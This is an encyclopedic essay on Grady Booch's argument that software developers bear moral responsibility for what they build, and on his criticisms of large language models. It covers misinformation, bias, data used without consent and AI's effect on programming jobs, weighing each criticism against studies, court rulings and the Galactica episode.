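# Grady Booch on AI's Present Harms and the Responsibility of Software Developers

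## Grady Booch and his case that software developers are morally responsible

Grady Booch (born 1955) is an American software engineer, best known as one of the three creators of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams that engineers use to plan and describe software. Since the early 2000s he has argued that writing software is a moral act for which developers are responsible. He now applies that view to artificial intelligence. He objects to misinformation, bias, secretive companies and concentrated power, and he thinks that fear of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, distracts from these problems. Much of what he says about AI concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write, answer questions and produce computer code.

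Booch grew up in Amarillo, Texas, and built his first computer at twelve. He graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 1977, then managed software projects for missile and space launches at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. In the early 1980s he and two classmates founded Rational Software, which made tools for programmers. He developed UML in the 1990s with Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh, and the IEEE Computer Society (2016) gave him its Computer Pioneer Award for the work that led to it. IBM bought Rational in 2003 and named him an IBM Fellow. He stayed until December 2025, by the end as chief scientist for software engineering in the company's research division. Some profiles wrongly say he won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He gave the Turing Lecture of BCS, the British professional body for computing, in 2007.

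### The writings, 2002 to 2020

In an essay of December 2002, when he was still at Rational, Booch called software development both a privilege and a deep responsibility, a description he has repeated ever since. Most of the essay is about competence. People and organisations depend on software, so developers owe them systems that work. A bad system may only annoy its users and waste their time, but at worst it can kill people. Booch also asked whether a developer would choose to work on a system that might take away another person's time, liberty or life. He wrote that engineering cannot answer this question and that each developer has to weigh it by their own beliefs. He allowed that a failed project is partly the team's failure, but he placed the final responsibility on the individual and did not accept the organisation as an excuse.

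Over the next few years, Booch gave more attention to the purpose of software. In his Turing Lecture, according to BCS's *The promise, the limits, the beauty of software*, he told engineers that they should not build everything they can. He also apologised for his industry, which he thought was lucky not to have killed more people. In *Morality and the Software Architect*, Booch (2008) raised possible examples as open questions: technology that tracks a person's activities in fine detail, unrestricted access to all information, and complete anonymity online. He considered technology itself neither good nor evil and thought the moral issue lay in its use. He also described morality as another force for engineers to weigh when looking for a reasonably good solution. This is a fairly modest claim, since an engineer weighing several forces will sometimes let one be outweighed.

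In *The Dark Side of Software Engineering*, Booch (2009) again traced wrongdoing to people, through how they design systems and organisations and how they attend to the ethics of what they have made. Booch (2013) went further in *The Human and Ethical Aspects of Big Data*, writing that every line of code represents "a moral decision" and that every bit of data someone collects, analyses or displays also has moral implications.

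Booch has since varied the wording. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher who took notes at a keynote Booch gave in 2015, recorded him as saying that every line of code has "human and ethical implications". By March 2018 Booch had tweeted, "Every line of code represents an ethical and moral decision". Robert C. Martin, a programmer and author with a wide following among developers, proposed the tweet as a motto for the profession in *We Programmers* (2018). In a 2020 interview with Brian Runciman for BCS, Booch said that every line comes to represent an ethical decision because software now fills the gaps in ordinary life.

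A line of code can have "implications" that its author never thought of, but it involves a "decision" only if somebody made a choice. If the moral issue lies in how people use a technology, as the 2008 column says, then a developer makes a moral decision only to the extent that they can foresee that use.

### The argument in premises, and what he asks for

Booch writes as an essayist and does not number his steps. Set out as an argument, his position runs roughly as follows:

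- Software now shapes most of life.
- The choices developers make in designing it affect people who had no say in them.
- Whoever makes such a choice knowingly answers for it.

It follows that developers answer for what they build, whoever employs them.

Booch asks fairly concrete things of individual developers. In 2002 he wanted them to argue against unrealistic schedules and to demand good work from their colleagues. In *Three stories*, a piece for the magazine *IEEE Software*, he asked them to explain computing patiently to the people around them, and to write to lawmakers about what really happens when someone clicks on a link or posts on Facebook. In 2020 he told Runciman that ethics has to appear in executable code as well as in pleasant slides.

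He asks much less of companies in these texts. In the 2007 lecture he complained about managers who rush their developers to gain a foothold in a market, and wished the industry would talk more openly about its mistakes. In a 2013 interview with BCS he said that building systems that are hard to break had not been an economic concern in the past. He criticized how firms behave but proposed no mechanism for changing it.

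Booch has not clearly asked for a binding professional code either. In his 2008 column he asks whether software architects should have one, but he does not call for a code with legal force or for the licensing of programmers in his 2002 or 2009 essays. When he raised the question, the two main American computing societies, ACM and IEEE-CS, had already approved a voluntary code, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, as the standard for teaching and practice. Martin (2014) sketched another, starting with a promise not to cause harm on purpose. He left each programmer to define harm and accepted that some would see weapons work as the best way to prevent it. Booch's appeal to each developer's own beliefs has the same gap, because it obliges programmers to think about the question but gives them no way to tell when their answer is wrong.

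### Does every line carry a moral decision?

Booch has a personal reason for saying that software shapes most of life. In 2007 he told Runciman that a CT scan had revealed an aneurysm, and that he would probably be dead if careless programmers had written the scanner's software.

The first problem with Booch's case is that it treats "every line" of code as a moral decision. In the Turing Lecture he estimated that about 15 million people worked in software, that 30 percent of them were hands-on programmers, and that this group wrote some 33 billion new or changed lines a year. That comes to about 7,300 lines each, or roughly thirty every working day. Most of these lines do routine things such as renaming a variable, closing a file or moving a button. A programmer who treated all thirty as moral decisions would have little attention left for a line that did raise a moral question.

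Two arguments support the slogan. The first concerns scale. O'Reilly's *Software Architecture Has Ethical Consequences* argues that developers who decide how a program behaves also decide what its users can and cannot do, "in ways more inflexible than law", because nobody can appeal against a required field on a form. Small effects also add up. If a needless field takes five seconds to fill in and a million people fill it in once, its designer has taken up almost 1,400 hours of other people's time. The second argument is that nobody can be sure in advance which lines of code are trivial. Martin's example in *We Programmers* is Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car struck and killed in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. He wrote that the car might not have hit her if a single condition somewhere in the code had evaluated differently.

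Neither defence establishes the literal claim, but together they support a weaker one, that any line might turn out to matter and that its author often cannot tell by looking at it. That is a good reason for care and testing, the duty of competence that takes up most of the 2002 essay. It gives less support to the idea that programmers make ethical choices all day long.

Herzberg's death also supports the premise about people who had no say. She was not a customer of the company whose car hit her and had agreed to nothing. The premise is less secure for ordinary users, since some of them can switch to another product, but a taxpayer or a patient usually cannot. The existence of such people does not settle what a developer owes them, and Booch's own remarks on privacy leave the question open. In the 2013 BCS interview he suggested that the privacy of recent generations might be a historical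 aberration. He also said that governments prefer a lopsided transparency, in which citizens are visible and the state is not. He described his volunteer work with endangered monk seals in Hawaii, where concealing the animals' whereabouts does more good because public information draws crowds that disturb them. He concluded that one has to find the right middle ground.

### Many hands, and the power to refuse

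The premise that people must answer for what they knowingly choose is the hardest to apply, because so many people contribute to a large system. When many people help produce an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Excuses, Excuses*, a paper on the professional identity of AI developers, takes the idea from the political theorist Dennis Thompson and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who examined the excuses it makes available. An engineer can point to the specification and a manager can point to the engineer who signed off the work, and both may be telling the truth.

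"We programmers killed her," Martin wrote of the Herzberg case, but he did not suggest that any individual had acted maliciously or even negligently. He doubted that anyone would ever find the faulty line of code, because neural networks are so hard to interpret. His "we" includes millions of programmers who never worked on the car. It expresses solidarity, and perhaps shame, without identifying anyone who should have acted differently.

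Booch's refusal to let people hide inside an organisation is a fair reply to a developer who knew of a danger and kept quiet, but a weaker one where nobody knew. He has given reasons to think such ignorance is common. In 2007 he said that the average developer lacks the core skills to build secure, distributed systems. At the 2015 keynote, according to Spinellis's notes, he asked how anyone would debug systems that learn, and Booch (2016) predicted that people would teach the next generation of systems instead of programming them. His stress on professionalism points towards a duty not to take on work that one does not understand, although one could conclude from his remarks about developers' skills and learning systems that ignorance excuses a good deal.

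Tricia Griffin, a lecturer in AI ethics at Maastricht University, divides responsibility in a more workable way. In the university's *AI's moral architects*, she accepts for practical reasons that legal responsibility should rest with the companies that deploy a system or with their chief executives, but she expects developers, as moral agents, to account for their choices. On that view, several people can each be responsible for their own part without reducing anyone else's responsibility. Griffin asks less of the individual than Booch did in 2002, and her position is easier to defend.

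An employee may also see the problem clearly and be unable to do anything about it. Booch's best-known story about integrity shows how much support a refusal needs, though he may not have intended it to. As a young lieutenant at Vandenberg, he was helping to choose a contractor for a display system that tracked launches when one of the bidders called him. The man mentioned that his company's stock would probably rise, suggested that Booch invest, and offered to help if he lacked the money. Booch wrote a memo and called his security officer. They arranged a second call, recorded it, and caught the man repeating the offer. The man lost the bid and, Booch understood, spent time in federal prison. Booch deserves credit for reporting him at once, but he had the support of federal law, a security officer and his chain of command. A programmer whose employer wants something harmful but legal has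 none of that support.

Booch knows that dissent is difficult, and devoted a column, *Speaking Truth to Power* (Booch, 2007), to its pitfalls and contradictions. Some firms make it easier. *Toward a Discussion of Morality and Code* (Taft, 2007) reported that ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy, did not force employees to work on military projects. But that freedom depended on strong demand for the firm's services. ThoughtWorks was selling all the work it could do, and its founder admitted that social aims would give way if revenue fell short.

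Griffin and colleagues found evidence of this difficulty in long interviews with 40 AI developers, who recognised ethical dilemmas in their work but had limited guidance and faced significant barriers to acting on them. One, who worked in robotics, said that it was up to the developers to think about the best way. The researchers also found large gaps between how developers saw themselves and what their jobs involved. According to *Excuses, Excuses*, AI developers do feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but they lack a community that could scrutinise their choices. Forty interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that Booch is right about conscience and too hopeful about what it can achieve unaided. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, drew on 75 interviews with technologists and found that some ethics work has gained legitimacy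 by borrowing the authority of automation and numbers. Booch's wish to see ethics in executable code would fit that pattern, but a developer who simply objects that a project is wrong has no metric to support the objection.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a written code of ethics changes what people say they would do. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each involving an ethical choice, and asked how they would respond. Some participants were told to consider the code of the ACM, the main international society for computing, while a comparison group was not. "We were unable to find any effect," Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), and he asked what else the profession could do. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website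 that summarises software research for practitioners, drew attention to a follow-up result that participants who had heard a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, though the sample for that comparison was very small.

The experiment measured answers to hypothetical questions after a single reminder, and participants had nothing to lose. By contrast, the honour code that shaped Booch at the Air Force Academy forbade cadets to lie, cheat or steal, or to tolerate those who did, and a cadet who cheated on a test faced dismissal. The null result is therefore evidence against written codes without enforcement, but the experiment did not test enforced codes. *Of Boilers, Bit, and Bots* (Booch, 2015) compares computing with the Industrial Revolution on these questions of risk and responsibility. Steam boilers became safer largely because insurers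 and legislatures imposed inspections and construction standards, which supports relying on institutions more than on private conscience.

### A programmer and the tax records

Booch applied his view to a current case in February 2026, in *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026), an episode of Oxide and Friends, a podcast for engineers. He asked whether developers would want to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and help write software that pulls information from the Internal Revenue Service to find immigrants. He described the information as illegally obtained. He said anyone who wanted to do that work could go ahead, but they had to apply their own ethics to it.

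The example suits his argument far better than "every line of code" does. The people in the records handed over their details because tax law required it, and had no say in any later use. The programmer doesn't have to predict how the work will be used, because the assignment states its purpose. Many people are still involved, from the official who gives the order to the administrator who opens the database, but everyone who knows the purpose bears some responsibility. Even if a court found the data transfer lawful, the programmer would still have to decide whether to help.

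A programmer who refuses to work on a project may lose their job and delay the project only for as long as it takes to hire a replacement. This limits what refusal can prevent, but a programmer who stays is still a participant. Someone with savings and other job offers has less excuse for staying than someone without them.

Booch's rule also forbids strikingly little. The way he framed the question makes his disapproval plain, but a programmer who thinks it over, concludes that enforcing immigration law is right, and builds the tool has followed Booch's rule. To say that this programmer chose wrongly, Booch would need to explain what the state may do with tax records, and he did not do so in that conversation.

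### Code that no person wrote

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, which complicates the view that each line represents a decision. Suppose a developer asks a language model for a job application form, and the model adds a required field for date of birth because many forms in its training data had one. The employer can now screen out older applicants, even though nobody decided to make that possible.

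Booch uses language models himself, for code in Swift, Python, PHP and JavaScript. On Oxide and Friends, he compared them to an energetic intern who won't shut up and who needs guidance. He also calls them unreliable narrators. Especially for very critical work, he keeps what he called an "air gap" between the model and his production code (the code that real users depend on), and reviews the output himself before it goes in. This practice suggests that developers make the ethical decision when they accept the code. A developer who sees a date-of-birth field in a generated form and lets it through has chosen it, just as if they had typed it.

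He also compares the arrival of these models to the arrival of compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code. The comparison partly explains why developers are responsible for code a model writes, since nobody excuses a programmer because a compiler produced the machine code. But a compiler is supposed to preserve what the programmer specified, whereas a language model fills in whatever the request didn't specify, which is how the date-of-birth field got in. The person giving the instructions can't know what they have chosen until they read the result.

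Reading generated code takes skill, and Booch said on the podcast that people without experience cannot tell when a model is misleading them. It also takes time, and a team whose models produce code faster than anyone can read it will end up approving some of it unread. In that case, the knowing choice is to release unexamined code, and it is usually made by whoever set the deadline and the size of the team. That places more responsibility on managers and companies than Booch did in 2002, when he called failure ultimately the individual's. His own air gap is a personal rule. He told the podcast's hosts that other organisations face different risks and might reasonably do otherwise, so each employer still has to decide how much of the code a person must read.

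## Misinformation, bias and data used without consent

In April 2023 Booch told *The Institute*, a magazine for members of the engineering society IEEE, that large language models use people's information without consent, show racial and sexual bias, produce misinformation at scale, and give an illusion of understanding. Margo Anderson reported these four objections in *'AI Pause' Open Letter Stokes Fear and Controversy* (2023). Booch had signed the letter, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not argue for his objections in detail, so their strength depends on how the models work and what researchers have measured since.

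### Plausible text and the unreliable narrator

Misinformation and the illusion of understanding both come from the way these models learn, which The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* describes as a word-guessing game. The AI researcher Andrew Ng explained in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (2022) that training rewards a model for producing likely text, and a model that makes up facts can score well. If someone asks for a reference, the model can combine a real researcher's name, a real journal and a sensible title into a paper that nobody wrote. This can happen because each part is likely and the first stage of training doesn't include a check that the paper exists.

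Companies now train models further using people's ratings of their answers, and often connect the models to a search engine. Both steps can reduce errors, but neither reliably shows the user which sentences to doubt.

Booch calls a language model an "unreliable narrator", a term from literary criticism for a storyteller whose account the reader cannot take at face value. A novelist usually plants clues that the narrator is unreliable, but a language model's mistakes come in the same confident prose as its correct answers. In a 2024 interview with the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer, transcribed on Coconote, Booch called this the polite version. He said, less politely, that the models let people build "global scale bullshit generators". He used "unreliable narrator" again on Oxide and Friends in February 2026 and, according to the episode notes, in June on Kent C. Dodds's podcast, in *Software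 architecture, human judgment, and AI's limits with Grady Booch*.

He thinks inexperienced users are most at risk because they have nothing to compare the answer with. On Oxide and Friends, he gave the example of a "code smell", a programmer's feeling that code is badly put together even though it runs. An experienced engineer notices it and looks closer, while a beginner sees only that the program works. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* argued similarly about science in 2022, saying that an authoritative tone makes readers new to a subject falsely certain that they have learned something true.

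Booch goes further and says that the models understand nothing. In the 2024 interview he said that they do not reason, and he argued that human intelligence grew out of having a body and acting in the world, which a system trained mostly on text has never done. By February 2026 he had narrowed the claim, accepting that models can do induction and deduction but not abduction, the invention of theories to explain data. He said a model trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never have discovered cells or viruses. Cells are a poor example because Robert Hooke described them in 1665. Viruses are a better one, but scientists discovered them by filtering infected sap in a laboratory, so a human who could only read old papers might have missed them too.

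The narrower claim, that models are unreliable narrators, is easier to defend than the claim that they do not reason at all. Models now write mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line, which is hard to reconcile with the broader claim. But those proofs are trustworthy because the checker rejects false steps. Someone asking about a medicine or a court case has no such checker, so even a model that reasons well can be unreliable for them.

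### Galactica

Booch's best-known quarrel over misinformation predates ChatGPT. On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. The company said the model could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles, and it put a public demonstration online. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, tweeted that a user could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November.

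According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Galactica beat the best rival models on scientific benchmarks despite being trained on less data. But people who tried the demonstration quickly found that it invented papers, sometimes attributing them to real scientists, and that it would write about the history of bears in space as readily as about protein complexes. Nobody would believe the bear story, so it did no harm, but scientists worried about errors in subjects where a reader might not notice them.

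Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about things he knew and reported that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. He feared that fake papers would flow into a publishing system that depends on peer review and trust, and he called for new ethical rules. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, predicted that high school students would love Galactica and wrote that everyone else "should be terrified". Booch called it "little more than statistical nonsense at scale", as quoted by Amit Raja Naik in a 2024 newsletter for *Analytics India Magazine*. He also called it amusing, dangerous and unethical.

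Black supported his view with examples and described how the damage would occur. Booch gave no argument for his judgement, and its first half is unfair because the model did well on mathematical reasoning. The critics were also not entirely independent of one another. Marcus wrote in *AGI will not happen in your lifetime* that he and Booch rarely disagree and sometimes "tag team" LeCun on Twitter. Booch says he kept pressing LeCun about Galactica's implications until LeCun blocked him.

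LeCun defended Galactica most fully in comments on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work he hypes* (2022). He described it as a research project rather than a product, and as a very good predictive keyboard, which suggests what an author might type next. He said critics had given it prompts about the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass and then announced the end of society, which he likened to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them. He also said that most of these critics had never tried Galactica, and that the team was so distraught by the reaction that it took the demonstration down itself.

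Gelman replied that those prompts were fair tests if Meta wanted outsiders to find weaknesses, since other people might want to produce such articles in bulk. The keyboard comparison also fits badly with LeCun's own tweet, in which he said the program would generate a paper. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the home page invited visitors to submit titles for encyclopedia articles.

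Ross Taylor of the Galactica team later said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), that eight people had done the work, far fewer than on other language models of the time. He said they had too much to do and "lost situational awareness" when they put a base model, one that has had only the word-guessing stage of training, online without checking it first. The team had hoped to learn what scientists would ask and had put four warnings about invented facts on the demonstration, but Taylor accepted that they should have known better. Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat for *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the company had probably misjudged what people would expect, and that Galactica made things up less often than other models because of its scientific training.

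These admissions support Booch's complaint about the release better than his complaint about the model. A team under pressure left out a step it knew about, which fell short of the duty of competence in his 2002 essay. The withdrawal protected few people, because OpenAI released ChatGPT with the same flaw thirteen days later, and according to VentureBeat it had 100 million users within two months. OpenAI stated the flaw plainly in its announcement, which may partly explain the gentler reception. Ng suspected another reason was that many people already distrusted Meta. He would have preferred limited trials before a public demonstration, and less abuse of the researchers.

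### Did the damage to science come?

In August 2024 LeCun reopened the argument. According to Naik, he blamed Marcus, Booch and Black for killing Galactica with prophecies of doom, and said that language models had not hurt scientific publishing, "let alone destroyed" it, and had if anything helped it. Black answered that LeCun had killed Galactica himself by promising too much.

LeCun was right that publishing survived, and later research supports part of his claim that the models helped. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) analysed data from three major repositories of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They found that language models help researchers write papers faster, lower the barrier for those whose first language is not English, and lead authors to a wider range of earlier work. But they also found that traditional signs of quality, such as complex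 language, are becoming unreliable. Editors and reviewers short of time have long used good writing as a rough sign of careful work, and fluent text now takes almost no effort to produce. This is close to what Black feared, though slower and less dramatic than a flood of fakes.

Chatbots have also continued to invent references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and Errors in the Bibliographic Citations Generated by ChatGPT*, had two versions of the chatbot write short papers on 42 topics. The older model, GPT-3.5, invented 55 percent of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked the later GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health and found that it invented 35 of its 176 references, or 20 percent. The newer model still had the problem, but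 the two experiments covered different subjects, so they cannot show that progress stopped after GPT-4.

The second experiment is also relevant to Booch's worry about inexperienced users. GPT-4o invented 6 percent of its references on depression, a heavily studied illness, but nearly 30 percent on binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller literatures. Galactica's developers had similarly warned, in notes published with the model, that it was more likely to make things up about less cited concepts. If that pattern is general, models are least reliable on the subjects where the fewest readers can spot their errors.

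Experts miss these errors too. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, checked the 4,841 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. In January 2026 it reported about 100 invented references in 51 of them. The specialists who wrote and reviewed those papers evidently had not looked the references up, so their experience did not help. The conference's organisers replied that a bad reference does not by itself make a paper's findings wrong. That is fair, and only about one paper in a hundred was affected, but invented references are still surprising at a leading AI conference.

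### News and elections

Outside science, the largest test of misinformation in everyday AI answers was *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31 percent, and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. The results were somewhat better than in a smaller BBC test earlier that year.

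The headline figure needs some care because it counts poor attribution along with false statements, and broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies credit their work. The 20 percent figure is a better measure of Booch's charge, and it is high for products that could search the web. A search engine can stop a model from inventing a source, but the model may still misreport a real one.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. NPR reported the results that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. The nonprofit found that 14 percent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A voter who gets the wrong deadline may find out only after it has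 passed. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said the ordinary website gave comparable results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

Both tests used honest questions, so they measure mistakes, not deliberate propaganda. They do show that "misinformation at scale" is a reasonable description, mainly because so many people use ChatGPT. VentureBeat put its weekly users at 100 million in November 2023, and OpenAI reported 800 million in October 2025. If each person asked the same number of questions, the share of false answers would have had to fall by seven eighths to keep the total number of false answers from rising. The available tests do not show a fall that large. Many of the additional answers were also correct and useful, which Booch's charge leaves out.

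### Bias

A language model learns prejudice by learning which words tend to occur together. If its training text more often describes engineers as men, or mentions a group mostly in connection with crime, those associations affect what the model predicts when a name or a label appears in a request. Removing the worst material only partly solves the problem. Galactica was trained largely on scientific writing and, according to its developers, produced much less abusive text than other models, but it still showed bias on some measures. Scientific papers also have gaps in whom they study and how they describe those people.

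Omar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on medical advice in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, each in 32 versions that changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the same patients without a label. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered justified. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as rich.

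Because only the label changed, differences in illness cannot explain the results. The experiment also shows that bias can mean too much treatment as well as too little. It did not follow real patients, whose doctors might have overruled the advice, and later models may do better. But it confirms that the bias Booch described in 2023 goes well beyond offensive language and can affect important decisions.

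Booch reads generated code before he uses it, but this kind of review may not work as well for biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of one race. Without AI, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90 percent of the time. Each recommendation looks reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when somebody counts the choices. This makes it harder to catch than a faulty line of code, and regular audits by an employer are better suited to finding it than individual users are.

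### Consent

Booch's remaining charge, that companies use people's data without consent, is the easiest to establish. Companies train most language models on text that automated programs have copied from the internet, without asking the people who wrote it. Those people can't easily withdraw their writing afterwards, because training spreads each document's influence across billions of numbers inside the model, and deleting the original file doesn't change those numbers. Most people can't find out whether a model was trained on their writing, because companies rarely publish a full list of their training data.

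American courts have considered whether using data without consent wrongs anyone mainly as a question of copyright. In June 2025, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which permits some copying without permission. He did not extend this ruling to the millions of pirated books the company had downloaded and kept. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

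Despite its size, the settlement did not establish that companies need authors' permission to train models on their books. The claim that survived Alsup's ruling was about piracy. On his reasoning, a company can buy a book, scan it and train a model on it without the author's permission. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model, unlike a schoolchild, can produce countless competing works almost instantly. He ruled for Meta on the evidence before him but thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. Both were trial judges, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

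Neither case covers most of the people Booch was talking about. He spoke of people's information, which includes a forum post about an illness as well as a published novel. The person who wrote the post probably has no registered copyright and no share in any settlement, and may care far more about who reads the post than about payment. That person's objection is about privacy, and Booch's 2013 interview suggests his views on privacy are less settled than the word "consent" implies. He has not said whether he wants companies to ask everyone before they train a model, pay people afterwards, or leave out certain kinds of information, and each option would lead to a very different industry.

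## Jobs and the power of AI companies

In his 2016 TED talk, Booch asked how to organise society as the need for human labour of all kinds shrinks, but he left the question open. In early 2026 he told programmers that their profession is not ending, and he argued this at length on Oxide and Friends and in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026).

### The compiler analogy

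Booch describes the history of software engineering as rising levels of abstraction, with programmers handling less and less of the machine's detail. The operators of the first electronic computers plugged cables into boards. Their successors wrote assembly language, in which each instruction matches one operation of a particular machine. In the 1950s, programmers could write formulas in Fortran, and a compiler translated them into machine instructions. Later programmers built systems from ready-made libraries for tasks such as sending messages or drawing charts.

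Some skilled people felt threatened at each step. Assembly programmers said no machine could write code as tight as theirs, but Booch told The Pragmatic Engineer that they were wrong. Their skill lost its value, but the profession grew, by his estimate from thousands of programmers then to millions now.

His explanation is that when software becomes cheaper to write, people commission programs that were not worth paying for before, and somebody has to decide what those programs should do and make them work together. Gergely Orosz, who hosts The Pragmatic Engineer, told him about a neighbour, an accountant, who had used ChatGPT to write scripts for her team. Booch was delighted and compared her to the artists and hobbyists who took up personal computers. On Oxide and Friends, the hosts described a colleague who had used Claude to write a program in a language he didn't know, for a part of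 a storage system he had never heard of. They said they would not have attempted the job otherwise.

Booch expects some people to lose their jobs. He named people who maintain the complicated tools for testing and releasing software, and people who build simple phone apps that a customer can now get by typing a request. He advised them to move up from writing programs to designing whole systems, where he expects demand to rise.

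Booch said early business software replaced whole floors of office workers who did accounts and payroll by hand. Cheaper payroll processing created more work for the programmers who automated it, but not for those clerks. Programmers also benefited because governments and companies in the 1960s and 1970s wanted far more software than anyone could build. His historical analogy holds for jobs today only if there is similar unmet demand and people are still needed to meet it.

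### The dispute with Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, expects much more of the work to be automated. A headline listed by The Pragmatic Engineer reports him saying that AI could replace software engineers in 6 to 12 months. Orosz put this to Booch as a prediction that software engineering "will be automatable in 12 months", and on Oxide and Friends Booch described it as a claim that software engineering is dead. Each version is stronger than the last. Booch's goes further than Orosz's because employers can keep paying people to do a job for years after it becomes automatable.

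Booch called the prediction "utter bullshit". He thinks Amodei misunderstands what engineers do. Code is one of their tools, but their job is to balance cost, physics, law, ethics and the needs of the people involved, and he said nothing Amodei describes automates those decisions. He also said coding agents have mostly learned from problems that programmers have solved hundreds of times, especially in web applications, while much of computing is outside that area. He added that Amodei runs a company that needs to make money and has stakeholders to impress.

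The remark about motive is a reason to check Amodei's predictions, but it doesn't prove them false. Orosz reminded Booch that Amodei had earlier predicted AI would write about 90 percent of code within roughly a year, which had sounded silly but came true. Booch agreed. Booch's point about familiar problems has also held up poorly. That same month, the Oxide hosts discussed an obscure storage program that was not something people had written hundreds of times.

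His point about decisions is better. Suppose a hospital wants a system to allocate operating theatres. Someone has to decide whether a long wait counts for more than a painful condition, and the hospital is still responsible for the answer if a model proposes it. But the hospital may need only two or three people to make such decisions, where it once employed twenty to carry them out. Booch shows that some human work remains, but not how much.

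### What agents do that compilers did not

A compiler follows what the programmer specified and does not do the next stage of the work. When someone asks a current AI agent for a booking system, the agent makes decisions about the database and the screens, writes the code, and writes and runs tests to find and correct its mistakes. It is doing part of the job that Booch tells programmers to move to.

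METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the figure at up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025, and estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. An agent that fails half of its longest tasks still needs somebody to catch its failures, which supports Booch for now. But his advice to move up a level assumes that the tools won't reach that level for a while, and the trend gives little reason to expect that.

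Some practitioners think the compiler analogy could still hold in a different form. After a retreat of about 60 industry figures, Verraes (2026) wrote in *Software Design in the Agentic Age* that specifications could replace code as the authoritative description of a system, while humans would still do the high-level design with help from AI. An agent that turned a complete specification into working code would act much like a compiler. But Verraes also advised companies to build systems that human engineers could take over again if necessary, a precaution few companies take with compilers.

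Amodei's twelve months are nearly over and companies still employ software engineers, so Booch was right that the profession would survive the year. Amodei was closer to right about how much of the work a model could do.

### Employment and output in 2026

If each developer produces twice as much software, demand must also double to keep the same number of developers employed. Researchers have measured parts of this relationship, but none has measured all of it at once.

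The most worrying employment figure comes from *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The paper did not find a general collapse in employment. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market for all newcomers may explain some of AI's apparent effect.

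Neither result is only about programmers, and the two studies cover different countries and measure different things. Both could be right if AI has reduced openings for beginners in certain occupations without reducing employment overall. That would still be bad news for many of the people who ask Booch for reassurance. He said that young developers in particular ask him whether they have chosen the wrong field, and he tells them that this is an exciting time to enter it, though experienced engineers have more reason to believe him than young developers do.

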